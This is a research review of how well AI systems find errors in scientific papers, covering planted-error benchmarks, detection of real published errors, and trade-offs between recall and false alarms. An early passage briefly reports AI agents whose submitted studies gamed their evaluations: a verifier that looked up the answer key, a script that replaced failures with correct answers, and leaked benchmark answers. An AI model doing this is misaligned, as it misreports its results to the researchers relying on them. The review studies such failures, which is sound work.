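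A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Criticisms the referees had labelled major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and those they had labelled minor did so in 24 of 120 (20%). Running the scripts showed which criticisms mattered. The referees' labels were only a rough guide, since they had called almost a quarter of the criticisms that overturned a conclusion minor (24 of 101). A similar step might have helped the agents in the shadow evaluation, because those agents gave serious and minor objections much the same weight.

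The 69% is recall on 16 drafts with a known flaw, and the 49% is the share of major criticisms that proved decisive, so these figures do not show that running code finds more errors than reading does. Maier does not report a test that gave the same drafts to both kinds of reviewer.

Access to the code did help in one episode. When the referees stopped because their credits had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

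- One study's verification program looked up the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Another agent submitted a study without noticing that it contained leaked benchmark answers. After the editor posted a warning, the agent checked its submission, found the leak in less than two minutes, and withdrew the study. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent was clearly able to find the leak, so it probably missed it at first because it hadn't looked.

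The agents were much worse at judging what correct numbers meant than at reproducing them. Their audits recomputed main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. But in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, the agents treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a service's usage limits as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Maier also notes that many of the agents used the same families of models and shared blind spots. About two-thirds ran on Claude, so a review by another agent was often not very independent.

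### ScientistCrew

Nguyen and Bagci built ScientistCrew, a system that writes a paper from completed experiments and tries to catch errors as they arise. It divides the writing among 30 specialised agents, and a program checks each agent's output before another agent uses it. For instance, the program recomputes every number from the raw results and confirms that each quotation appears in the cited abstract. Two auditing agents handle questions that need judgement, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence. If a check fails, the work goes back to the agent that produced it.

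In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised 8 false alarms, a precision of about 91% (85 of 93). Recall can't be calculated because the errors the checks missed weren't counted. Each failed check was counted once per round of fixes, so a problem that took two rounds could count twice. The largest group of errors concerned layout, such as a figure printed pages away from the text about it, so the checks stopped far fewer than 85 errors in the research itself.

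The researchers also planted 11 defects in one finished paper by changing five citations to point to the wrong paper and rewriting six claims to go beyond the evidence. The auditing agents found all 11 in each of three repeats. They raised two false alarms on the untouched claims (19 per repeat) and none on the untouched citations. Because the repeats used the same 11 defects, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 72% to 100%. Some of the planted claims were blatant, such as one that changed "not significant" to "significant".

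In the hand audit, two people checked five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single Claude Code agent, and found subtler errors. Only one of the 618 numbers they checked was wrong, but five sentences claimed more than their studies had tested. For example, one abstract stated that label noise (wrong labels in the training data) lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind.

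Three of the five sentences were in ScientistCrew's own papers, and its claim auditor had approved them. The auditor compared each sentence with a list of claims that the data supported. Once it had linked a sentence to a supported claim, it accepted the sentence's broader wording. When the researchers ran the same auditor without the list, it flagged one of the sentences it had approved. They then added a list of what the study had not tested and ran three versions of the check on all five papers:

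| Check | Overclaims found (of 5) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 173) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 | 24 | 11% |
| Auditor with a list of untested claims | 4 | 21 | 16% |
| Program that only searches for listed terms | 2 | 12 | 14% |

The original auditor caught three of these five errors (60%), compared with all of the planted ones, but five errors are too few for a reliable estimate. With the new rules it caught four, but this improvement is also uncertain because Nguyen and Bagci wrote the rules after seeing which sentences the auditor had missed.

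ScientistCrew and the single agent both averaged 1.5 errors per finished paper on the two tasks that both attempted, although ScientistCrew produced about 90 times as much text along the way. Two papers per system are too few to show which is better, but the tie is less surprising given that some of the 85 errors the checks caught, such as incomplete files passed from one agent to the next, could arise only because ScientistCrew divides the work among many agents.

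## Detection of errors planted in papers

When evaluators plant errors in a paper, they can count them without an audit. The best model found 39% of the planted errors in a benchmark from November 2025, and another model found 99% in a different benchmark in July 2026. Models improved quickly over those months, but the benchmarks also differ in how hard their errors are to find and in what counts as finding one.

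### How to plant an error

For the FLAWS benchmark, Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. All first appeared online after January 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the originals in training. Peer review is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. *To Err Is Human* (2025) instead used papers that members of the team had co-written, and planted 90 mistakes in copies of them.

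In FLAWS, a language model listed each paper's main claims. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. For example, if a paper claimed that a new training method needs half as much data as an older one, the model could change the description of the experiment so that the two methods are tested on different datasets. The text would still read naturally, but the comparison would no longer support the claim.

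Researchers then check that the change is an error and that nothing gives it away. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together wrote 13,179 errors for FLAWS. Fresh copies of the same models discarded edits that explicitly pointed out an error or only repeated a limitation of the paper, then those that looked too easy to find. Another copy, told that someone had broken a claim, searched each altered paper, and the researchers dropped every error it found. Only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's passed all the filters and produced a readable PDF. The researchers kept one error per paper, which left 713 paper-error pairs. Human annotators examined 118 of these errors and judged 110 (93%) valid.

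Any edit can leave traces, such as a change of style, so a checker might react to the edit rather than the error. Harmless edits can test for this, because a checker that objects to them as often as to planted errors has not detected the errors. According to the review article *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits that broke the support for a paper's conclusions and 540 that left its soundness unchanged.

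The checker then reads the altered paper. Xi and colleagues gave it the PDF and asked it to find errors, because earlier work had shown that models find fewer flaws when asked for a general review. The checker returned excerpts that it thought contained an error, with the most serious first. A program compared each excerpt with the passages affected by the planted error:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one excerpt into the other ÷ words in the longer excerpt)

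A checker's excerpt counts as a match if its similarity to the planted passage is above 0.5 or if an LLM judge accepts it. For example, an excerpt that differs by 6 words from a 20-word passage has a similarity of 1 − 6 ÷ 20, or 0.7. Each paper has one planted error, so recall is the share of papers in which the checker found it. Two human annotators disagreed about whether the excerpt matched in 32 of 285 cases (11%).

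### Recall and the number of guesses

FLAWS allows a model up to ten excerpts per paper, and none may be longer than the longest passage affected by the error. Without these limits, a model could return the whole paper and always be right. Xi and colleagues report recall for each model's top three guesses and for all ten:

| Model | Top 3 guesses | Top 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
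| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's recall doubled with ten guesses instead of three, while Gemini's rose by only four percentage points. Gemini found about as many errors as DeepSeek with three guesses, but little more than half as many with ten.

The extra guesses also make more work for the reader. If GPT-5 made ten guesses on each of 100 papers and one guess matched the planted error in 39 of them, only 39 of its 1,000 guesses (4%) would concern a planted error. With three guesses per paper, 19 of 300 (6%) would. Some of the other guesses may describe real flaws in the original papers, but someone would have to check.

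The filters also lowered these scores. At the last filter, GPT-5 found 53% of its own remaining errors and Gemini found 47% of its own, and the researchers removed the errors each model found. The benchmark therefore consists of errors that at least one strong model missed. The last filter may also have hurt Gemini's ranking, because Gemini wrote 448 of the 713 errors.

In Litvak's test, some reviews were far longer. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error based partly on existing checklists. The table shows some of the systems tested, including two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

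| System | Errors found (of 100) | Total reports | Reports per error found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.042 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.045 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 | $0.030 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | about $8.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 | $0.077 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 | $0.007 |
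| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | not available |

Systems that reported more problems generally found more of the planted errors. Reviewer3 came last partly because it lists only a few high-priority problems per paper, which an editor may prefer to 50 or 70 comments. A difference of a few errors between systems could be due to chance. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and matches.

Combining different systems helped more than rerunning one. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors, but three runs of the same model found no errors that a single run had missed. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI auditors for computer code, repeated runs did raise recall, with a roughly constant number of false alarms for each additional error found. Combining models from different companies found more errors, but with more false alarms for each additional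 one.

### Which errors checkers find

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 74 papers from eight subject areas, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. A program found passages that could hold an error, one language model wrote the errors, and another removed those that looked like typos or were not actually wrong. The two most expensive models reviewed only 24 of the papers, and the main results come from those.

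The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the Chicago Human+AI Lab that has no connection with the company OpenAI. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the planted errors:

| Type of planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
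| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Small mathematical edit | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| Overall | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

The running summary helped with errors that a reader can notice only by comparing distant passages. It made almost no difference for small mathematical edits, such as a flipped sign, which a reader can check within one equation. Together, six models running in OpenAIReview found 83.3% of the errors.

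Some of the planted errors may not be errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined a sample of 40, ten of each type, and judged that 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Most of the doubtful ones were changed numbers or altered empirical claims. If the same proportion of the whole set is doubtful and OpenAIReview reported none of the doubtful ones, it found about 87% of the valid errors (0.716 ÷ 0.825). It probably reported some of them, so the true figure is likely lower.

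Zubeldia and colleagues varied the severity of the errors as well as their type. They planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 180 in 15 machine learning papers. Almost every paper had three altered copies, each with four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. A subtle mathematical error might flip the sign of a minor term, a clear one might drop a normalising factor, and a blatant one might produce an equation with impossible units.

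The table lists recall on the astrophysics papers first, then on the machine learning papers. The short prompt is a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one has 978 lines of instructions.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
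| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22% / 29% | 80% / 80% | 74% / 78% | 67% / 69% | 61% / 64% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9% / 16% | 42% / 42% | 19% / 24% | 44% / 56% | 29% / 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4% / 0% | 13% / 4% | 2% / 11% | 27% / 29% | 12% / 11% |

The long prompt more than doubled Claude Code's recall with the same model and tools, so a recall figure for Claude Code is hard to interpret unless the prompt is known. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check calculations when given the long one.

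Citation errors were the hardest to find in astrophysics. SKEPTHICAL, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, did best on them because it always retrieves and reads the cited papers. Claude Code could have retrieved them too, but never did. SKEPTHICAL lost this advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered that literature well enough for them to detect false statements about it. SKEPTHICAL's overall lead also depends on how GPT-5.5 is prompted. With a more concise version of the long prompt, GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of SKEPTHICAL on both sets of papers.

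The systems generally found a larger share of the more severe errors. SKEPTHICAL and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. One was the detector from *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of errors in papers. The systems ranked in almost the same order at every severity, so a benchmark with easier or harder errors would probably have produced a similar ranking.

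Missing information is harder to detect than wrong information. A checker can test an incorrect equation, but it can notice a deletion only if it knows what the paper should contain. All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best one.

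### The cost in false alarms

A checker can reach almost any recall by flagging more things as errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* therefore treats a recall figure as the result of one setting of an adjustable threshold, with little meaning unless the false-alarm rate at that setting is also given.

*SciReview* tests models on research texts that experts write with a few planted errors in each. It excludes mistakes that a model could find by looking up a fact, so the model has to work through the argument. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, 62%. Under an unusually strict rule that gave no credit for any run with a false alarm, its recall fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 45%.

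A model that finds three of four planted errors in a text but also raises one false alarm has an ordinary recall of 75% and a strict score of zero. If GPT-5.4's recall was about the same with and without false alarms, only about one in six of its runs had no false alarms (10 ÷ 62). The strict score suits someone who will act on every report without checking it. An editor who reads each report and can dismiss a bad one in a minute may still prefer GPT-5.4.

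A test of AI-written code shows a similar trade-off. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), the reviewing models found between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest count on both measures. That choice may be sensible if a missed defect would ruin an analysis and a wrong rejection only leads to another round of review.

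Real problems in the original papers make false alarms hard to count. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, SKEPTHICAL raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers. Checks by language models and programs found only three of them (2.8%) clearly false. The rest were either real problems or too ambiguous to settle, but all 106 would count as false alarms if every objection that didn't match a planted error were treated as false.

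By this measure, fewer than 9% of each system's objections to the astrophysics papers were clearly false, except for the two small review models. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable. Among those from the stronger systems, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Users of a public version of OpenAIReview liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. An LLM judge classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms and 49 as trivial. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and may have been more likely to vote on very good or very bad ones, so these counts don't measure the tool's precision.

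### CRED and policy evaluation papers

The highest recall is on CRED, a benchmark for economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes or subsidies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) developed it in *Verifying the Verifiers* after their University of Zurich project had generated 1,000 such papers with AI between January and April 2026. Checking every paper by hand would have cost too much, so they needed automated verifiers and a way to measure what those verifiers miss.

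CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) is based on a codebook that classifies the errors a policy evaluation paper can contain. Suppose a paper states that its data were downloaded from the US Census Bureau, that the analysis used a particular regression method, and that it found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each statement is either true or false, and a verifier with the relevant evidence should be able to check it.

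The September 2026 results use version 0.92 of the codebook. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to revise it and do not claim that it covers every error. CRED's recall therefore applies only to the kinds of error in the codebook, and doesn't show how often a verifier would notice a kind that nobody has classified yet.

The researchers tested 80 verifier configurations on papers with one known error each. The best recall rose quickly:

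| Period | Best recall | Errors missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 30% | about 70 |
| February 2026 | about 83% (five in six) | about 17 |
| July 2026 | 99% | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, scored 99% on CRED. CRED's results are much better evidence of progress than a comparison between FLAWS and CRED, because they come from a single benchmark. FLAWS also discarded errors that the models writing them could find, so the difference between its 39% and CRED's 99% does not measure improvement on equally difficult errors.

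The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Groups of mostly open-weight models were especially good value. These figures cover only low and moderate recall, and finding nearly every error may cost much more.

Recall fell when a paper contained two errors instead of one. The researchers tested this on 18 of the configurations, which did not include all of the newest models. This matters because papers written by AI seldom have only one error. If recall stayed at 99% and each detection were independent, a verifier would find every error in 95% of papers with five errors (0.99^5). At 83% recall, it would do so in about 40%. A drop in recall on such papers would lower both shares.

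Zubeldia and colleagues planted up to four errors in each altered paper and tested whether the severity of the other errors affected whether a system found a given one. They found no measurable effect. Every altered paper had more than one error, so they could not test whether the presence of other errors matters.

The verifiers' confidence scores were also poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated verifier is 95% confident, it is right about 95% of the time, so an editor could accept its confident judgements and send the others to a human reviewer. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable for deciding which papers can skip human review. Even if a verifier misses only one error in a hundred, an editor can't use such scores to find the paper with the missed error.

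High recall also does not guarantee high precision. The 99% recall and the precision result come from different models. With an expert's help, the researchers measured the precision of Codex with GPT-5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have since run an AI verifier on their 1,000 generated papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes *The Economist* as reporting that the verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. A single report of a severe error puts a paper among the 842, so false alarms would inflate that count and missed errors would reduce it.

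### Planted and natural errors

The main argument for planting errors is that large collections of papers with mistakes acknowledged by their authors remain scarce, as *PaperAudit-Bench* notes. Planting also lets an evaluator include errors that human reviewers usually overlook, and use papers too recent for the models to have memorised.

Planted errors can also be of realistic types. People judged most of the sampled errors in FLAWS and in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark to be genuine scientific errors, and domain experts chose those in SciReview. But this doesn't show that the errors are typical. A flipped sign, for example, is always a mistake, but researchers may rarely make it or may easily correct it before publication.

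Nguyen and colleagues caution that their benchmark may contain mostly mistakes that language models detect easily, because language models wrote and filtered the errors. Measured recall would then be too high. The filters in FLAWS have the opposite effect, because they keep only errors that a model had missed. Using planted errors instead of natural ones could therefore raise or lower measured recall, depending on how the researchers made the benchmark.

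A planted error may also be easier to find than a real one because it contradicts text that the evaluator left unchanged. Scientists who misunderstand a method usually write the whole paper to fit the misunderstanding. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model edit several passages to plant a single error.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes 25 fabricated results that agreed across the report, the results file and the log. A program that traced each number to its source could not detect them, but a language model flagged 23 and gave a sound reason for 21. This is some evidence that language models can detect consistent errors, although these errors were planted too.

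Few studies have tested the same checker on both planted and natural errors. ScientistCrew's auditor did better on planted defects than on natural overclaims, but the test included only five natural overclaims. The best model that Son and colleagues tested found only 21.1% of the real errors in SPOT, but it was a 2025 model, and the rules for counting a match differed from those in the 2026 benchmarks.

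Even if every planted error were realistic, the mix of error types could differ from that in real papers, and recall depends on the mix. OpenAIReview found 85.2% of experimental errors and 47.3% of small mathematical edits. Its recall would be about 76% on papers where three-quarters of the errors are experimental and the rest are mathematical edits, and about 57% if those proportions were reversed. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over the categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in published psychology papers.

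Litvak suggests estimating the natural mix from the checkers' results. If a checker finds 10% of planted errors of some kind, an evaluator could assume that real papers contain ten times as many such errors as it reports. The method fails for errors that no checker finds, such as the seven deletions, because multiplying zero reports gives zero. It also assumes that a checker finds planted and natural errors of the same kind equally often.

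Researchers can also plant copies of errors that occurred in real work. The astrophysics researchers took 11 of their 65 planted defects from objections that their AI reviewer had raised during actual analyses. Those defects are realistic, but an AI reviewer had already caught them once, so they are likely to make recall look too high.

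## Detection of real errors in published papers

Checkers seem to have become much better at finding real errors since May 2025, when the best model found about a fifth of those in the SPOT benchmark. A year later, a Google tool found 26 of 29 mathematical errors from the same benchmark. Estimates of precision range from 6% to 83%, partly because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper.

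### The errors in SPOT

Son and colleagues started with about 14,000 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a public website for research papers, and with comments from PubPeer. They used GPT-4o to select cases that named a specific place in the paper, such as an equation or a figure, which left about 27,000 cases. They then removed errors that a reader could find only with outside material, such as the code or another paper, and nearly all papers from before 2024, because those might have been in the models' training data. This left 273 cases. The team checked whether an author had acknowledged the error, read the papers, and kept 91 errors in 83 papers.

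The papers come from ten fields, including mathematics, biology and materials science, and average 17.5 images each. Their authors corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32. Son and colleagues removed many duplicated figures because they were so common among the candidates, so the mix of errors does not reflect how often each type naturally occurs.

Each model received the text and images of a paper and had to list every error with its location. Ten models read each paper in eight separate runs. The table shows average results for the five that did best:

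| Model | Precision | Recall | Errors found in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 3.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 3.2% | 5.8% | 14.1% |

The other five models each had a recall below 2%.

Part of the difficulty was the length of the papers. In a test on 36 non-mathematical errors, Son and colleagues gave the models only the page that contained each error. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 points for o3.

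The instructions may also have lowered recall. They limited the models to reporting flaws that directly undermine a paper's scientific validity, but some of the errors listed in SPOT do not. One chemistry paper is included because of mislabelled samples that did not change its conclusions. A model that followed the instructions strictly would not have reported such errors.

The results also depend heavily on the type of error:

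| Type of error | Number in SPOT | o3, one run | o3, four runs | GPT-4.1, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 | 33.6% | 67.5% | 1.5% |
| Duplicated figure | 27 | 0% | 0% | 41.1% |
| Inconsistent data | 18 | 13.1% | 25.7% | 19.2% |
| Statistical reporting | 4 | 45.7% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | 3 | 22.0% | 62.7% | 16.5% |
| Experimental set-up | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

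These are the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives slightly different percentages for four runs, with o3 at 62.6% on equation errors and GPT-4.1 at 44.4% on duplicated figures. In both sets of results, o3 was by far the best at mathematics but found no duplicated figures, while the much weaker GPT-4.1 found over 40% of them. Leaving out the duplicated figures would raise o3's overall recall from 21% to about 30%, so overall recall depends heavily on how many of them Son and colleagues kept.

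### What repeated runs add

Son and colleagues use a measure called pass@k, the share of listed errors that at least one of k runs finds. They estimate it from eight runs. If c of n runs found an error, the chance that k runs picked at random include at least one of those c is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs. If only one run found an error, 35 of those choices leave that run out, and the chance of including it is 1 − 35 ÷ 70, or 50%. If two runs found the error, 15 choices leave out both, and the chance of including at least one is 1 − 15 ÷ 70, or 79%. Pass@4 is the average of these chances over all 91 errors.

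For o3, pass@1 was 18.4%. Its recall was 21.1%, which should be almost the same, and the small difference probably comes from how Son and colleagues averaged the results. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each independent run, four runs would find about 56% of them (1 − 0.816^4). The four runs actually found 37.8%, so the chances must differ between errors, and o3 repeatedly missed some of them.

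If o3 had a 44% chance per run of finding each of 42% of the errors, and no chance of finding the rest, it would find 18% in one run and 38% in four, which matches its actual figures. More runs would never raise the total above 42%. The real chances surely vary more from error to error, but 29 of the 91 errors were duplicated figures or set-up errors, and o3 found none of these in any of its eight runs.

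Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, found few errors in any run, but tended to find different ones each time. Its pass@1 was 7.8%. If every error were equally likely to be found, four independent runs would catch 28% of them, close to the 25.9% observed. Rerunning a checker therefore helps much more when its misses are largely due to chance than when it cannot recognise the error at all.

Newer models can also miss the same error repeatedly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired after an earlier mistake. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the new version. OSVerify, a separate AI proof checker, then found another error that broke the proof.

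### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

By June 2026, recall on SPOT's mathematical errors was much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) tested recall on the 29 equation and proof errors in 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%), and the Paper Assistant Tool, which builds on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

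The tool first divides a paper into sections by theme and gives more computing time to the harder ones. Reviewing agents then check each section in depth, with access to the whole paper. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented theorems or papers.

This division is meant to avoid a problem with rerunning a model. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, in each run, reports ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. Ten runs would give someone about 100 reports to read, with a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them described the error.

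In one mathematics paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim without testing it. The Paper Assistant Tool constructed a counterexample showing that the main theorem did not hold.

Jayaram and colleagues list SPOT's original 21.1% alongside their own results but warn that the numbers are not directly comparable. The 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. o3 found about 34% of the equation and proof errors in one run and 63% to 68% over four runs. The single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro is best compared with the 34%. The four-run figure is a fairer comparison for the Paper Assistant Tool, which uses many calls per paper, although the figure covers only four calls.

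The grading was also looser. SPOT requires the right location and a matching description, while Jayaram and colleagues' grader accepted any description logically equivalent to the listed error. A team member then checked every grade. Accepting equivalent descriptions seems a better way to judge mathematics, where the same mistake can surface in several places, but some of the gain over o3 comes from this looser grading. Nobody has regraded o3's old reports this way, so the size of this effect is unknown.

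Newer models may also have been trained on the answers. Son and colleagues chose recent papers to prevent this in 2025, but the training data of a 2026 model could include the withdrawal notices, and the Paper Assistant Tool could have found them through its search. However, models don't seem to memorize retractions well. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models incorrectly classified between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have memorized more than those models, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of its improvement.

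The sample has only 29 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the tool's recall is about 74% to 96%. Jayaram and colleagues infer that a single model call on every arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. This applies only to the mathematical errors they selected, and only if each paper's authors had recognised the correct report among the wrong ones.

Earlier versions of the tool give some idea of how many reports were wrong. Google offered authors a review before they submitted to STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML 2026, and the tool reviewed over 4,700 papers. The survey of authors had 124 responses for STOC and 733 for ICML:

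| Authors who reported that | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found a theoretical gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Many authors evidently found the reviews useful even though a good part of the feedback was wrong. Authors know their own papers well and can dismiss a bad objection quickly, which an outside reader may not be able to do. Satisfied authors may also have been more likely to respond.

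### Larger collections of mathematical errors

SPOT is small because Son and colleagues required so much evidence for each error. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used the same archive of withdrawn papers with looser conditions and collected 1,225 cases. It excluded withdrawal notes that did not say what was wrong and errors that a reader could not find from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code.

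However, short withdrawal notes are hard to grade against. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tested a reviewing system on this set, reports that some reviews correctly identified a problem with the paper but did not exactly match the note. The strict grading counted these reviews as misses, so it understated what the system had found.

Authors also correct papers without withdrawing them. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues searched arXiv for mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had posted a new version with a comment about a faulty lemma, theorem or proposition. They checked the candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors.

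The errors vary in severity. One comment says that the authors corrected a calculation in a lemma and that the main results are unchanged. Another says that the proof of a lemma is wrong and that the authors no longer know whether their main result is true.

Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, to compare two ways of checking these papers. In the simpler one, the model reads the paper and lists the errors. In the other, it first rewrites each proof as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A final step collects the objections and locates them in the original paper.

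The modules make it easier to notice when a proof uses more than an earlier step established. In a competition problem, for example, one step showed only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but a later step assumed that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. A set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second.

Checking by modules found more errors and raised fewer unmatched reports, but both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. Their recall was much lower than the Paper Assistant Tool's on SPOT, even though Barkallah and colleagues required only the right location, not the right explanation. A likely reason is that they used a smaller model. Checking by modules also did better with the full-size GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers, so the gains from better models and better methods seem to add up.

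*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a non-trivial mistake in each of eleven recent AI-written preprints in which OpenAI had reported progress on major mathematical problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. These cases show that a current checker can find real errors in difficult mathematics, but they don't show what fraction of all errors it catches.

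### Real errors that nobody has listed

SPOT counts every reported error that is not on its list as false. It bases this rule on case studies in which experts examined reports by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four papers in mathematics and materials science. The only unlisted error the experts accepted as real was a surface area with the wrong unit, which made it 10,000 times too small.

Most of the other reports were misunderstandings. o3 objected that the chemistry paper with the mislabelled samples recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 but used 0.2. The lower numbers were for the final mixture, and 0.2 was for the acid before mixing. Other false reports came from converting PDFs into text. In an early attempt, both models reported mistakes that the conversion had introduced into a mathematics paper. After Son and colleagues improved the conversion, o3 reported no errors in that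 paper, although it does contain one.

A fifth case study shows the weakness of the rule. The paper argues that human carbon dioxide emissions hardly matter for the climate. o3 found its listed error, the use of a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural one. o3 also objected that the paper confuses the few years that a single molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air with the much longer time that a raised concentration takes to fall. This is a standard and correct objection to the paper's argument, but SPOT's rule counts it as a false positive because the author had not acknowledged it.

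Other studies have found many real problems outside their lists of known errors. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, recorded issues with eight of the twelve results in one paper, while the published correction covered only one. The researchers checked each issue by hand. Three were the same small omission, a condition missing from a definition's counterpart, and none affected the paper's main result. Most of these issues would count as false positives if the published correction were the answer key.

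*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) measured the effect for the related task of finding limitations that a paper does not mention. The researchers classified by hand 100 reports that matched nothing on their list. Only 13 were incorrect, while 27 described a plausible limitation that no reviewer had recorded, 40 were too specific to match a listed one, and 20 repeated something the paper already admitted. Limitations are more a matter of opinion than errors are, so the share of wrongly rejected reports is probably lower for errors.

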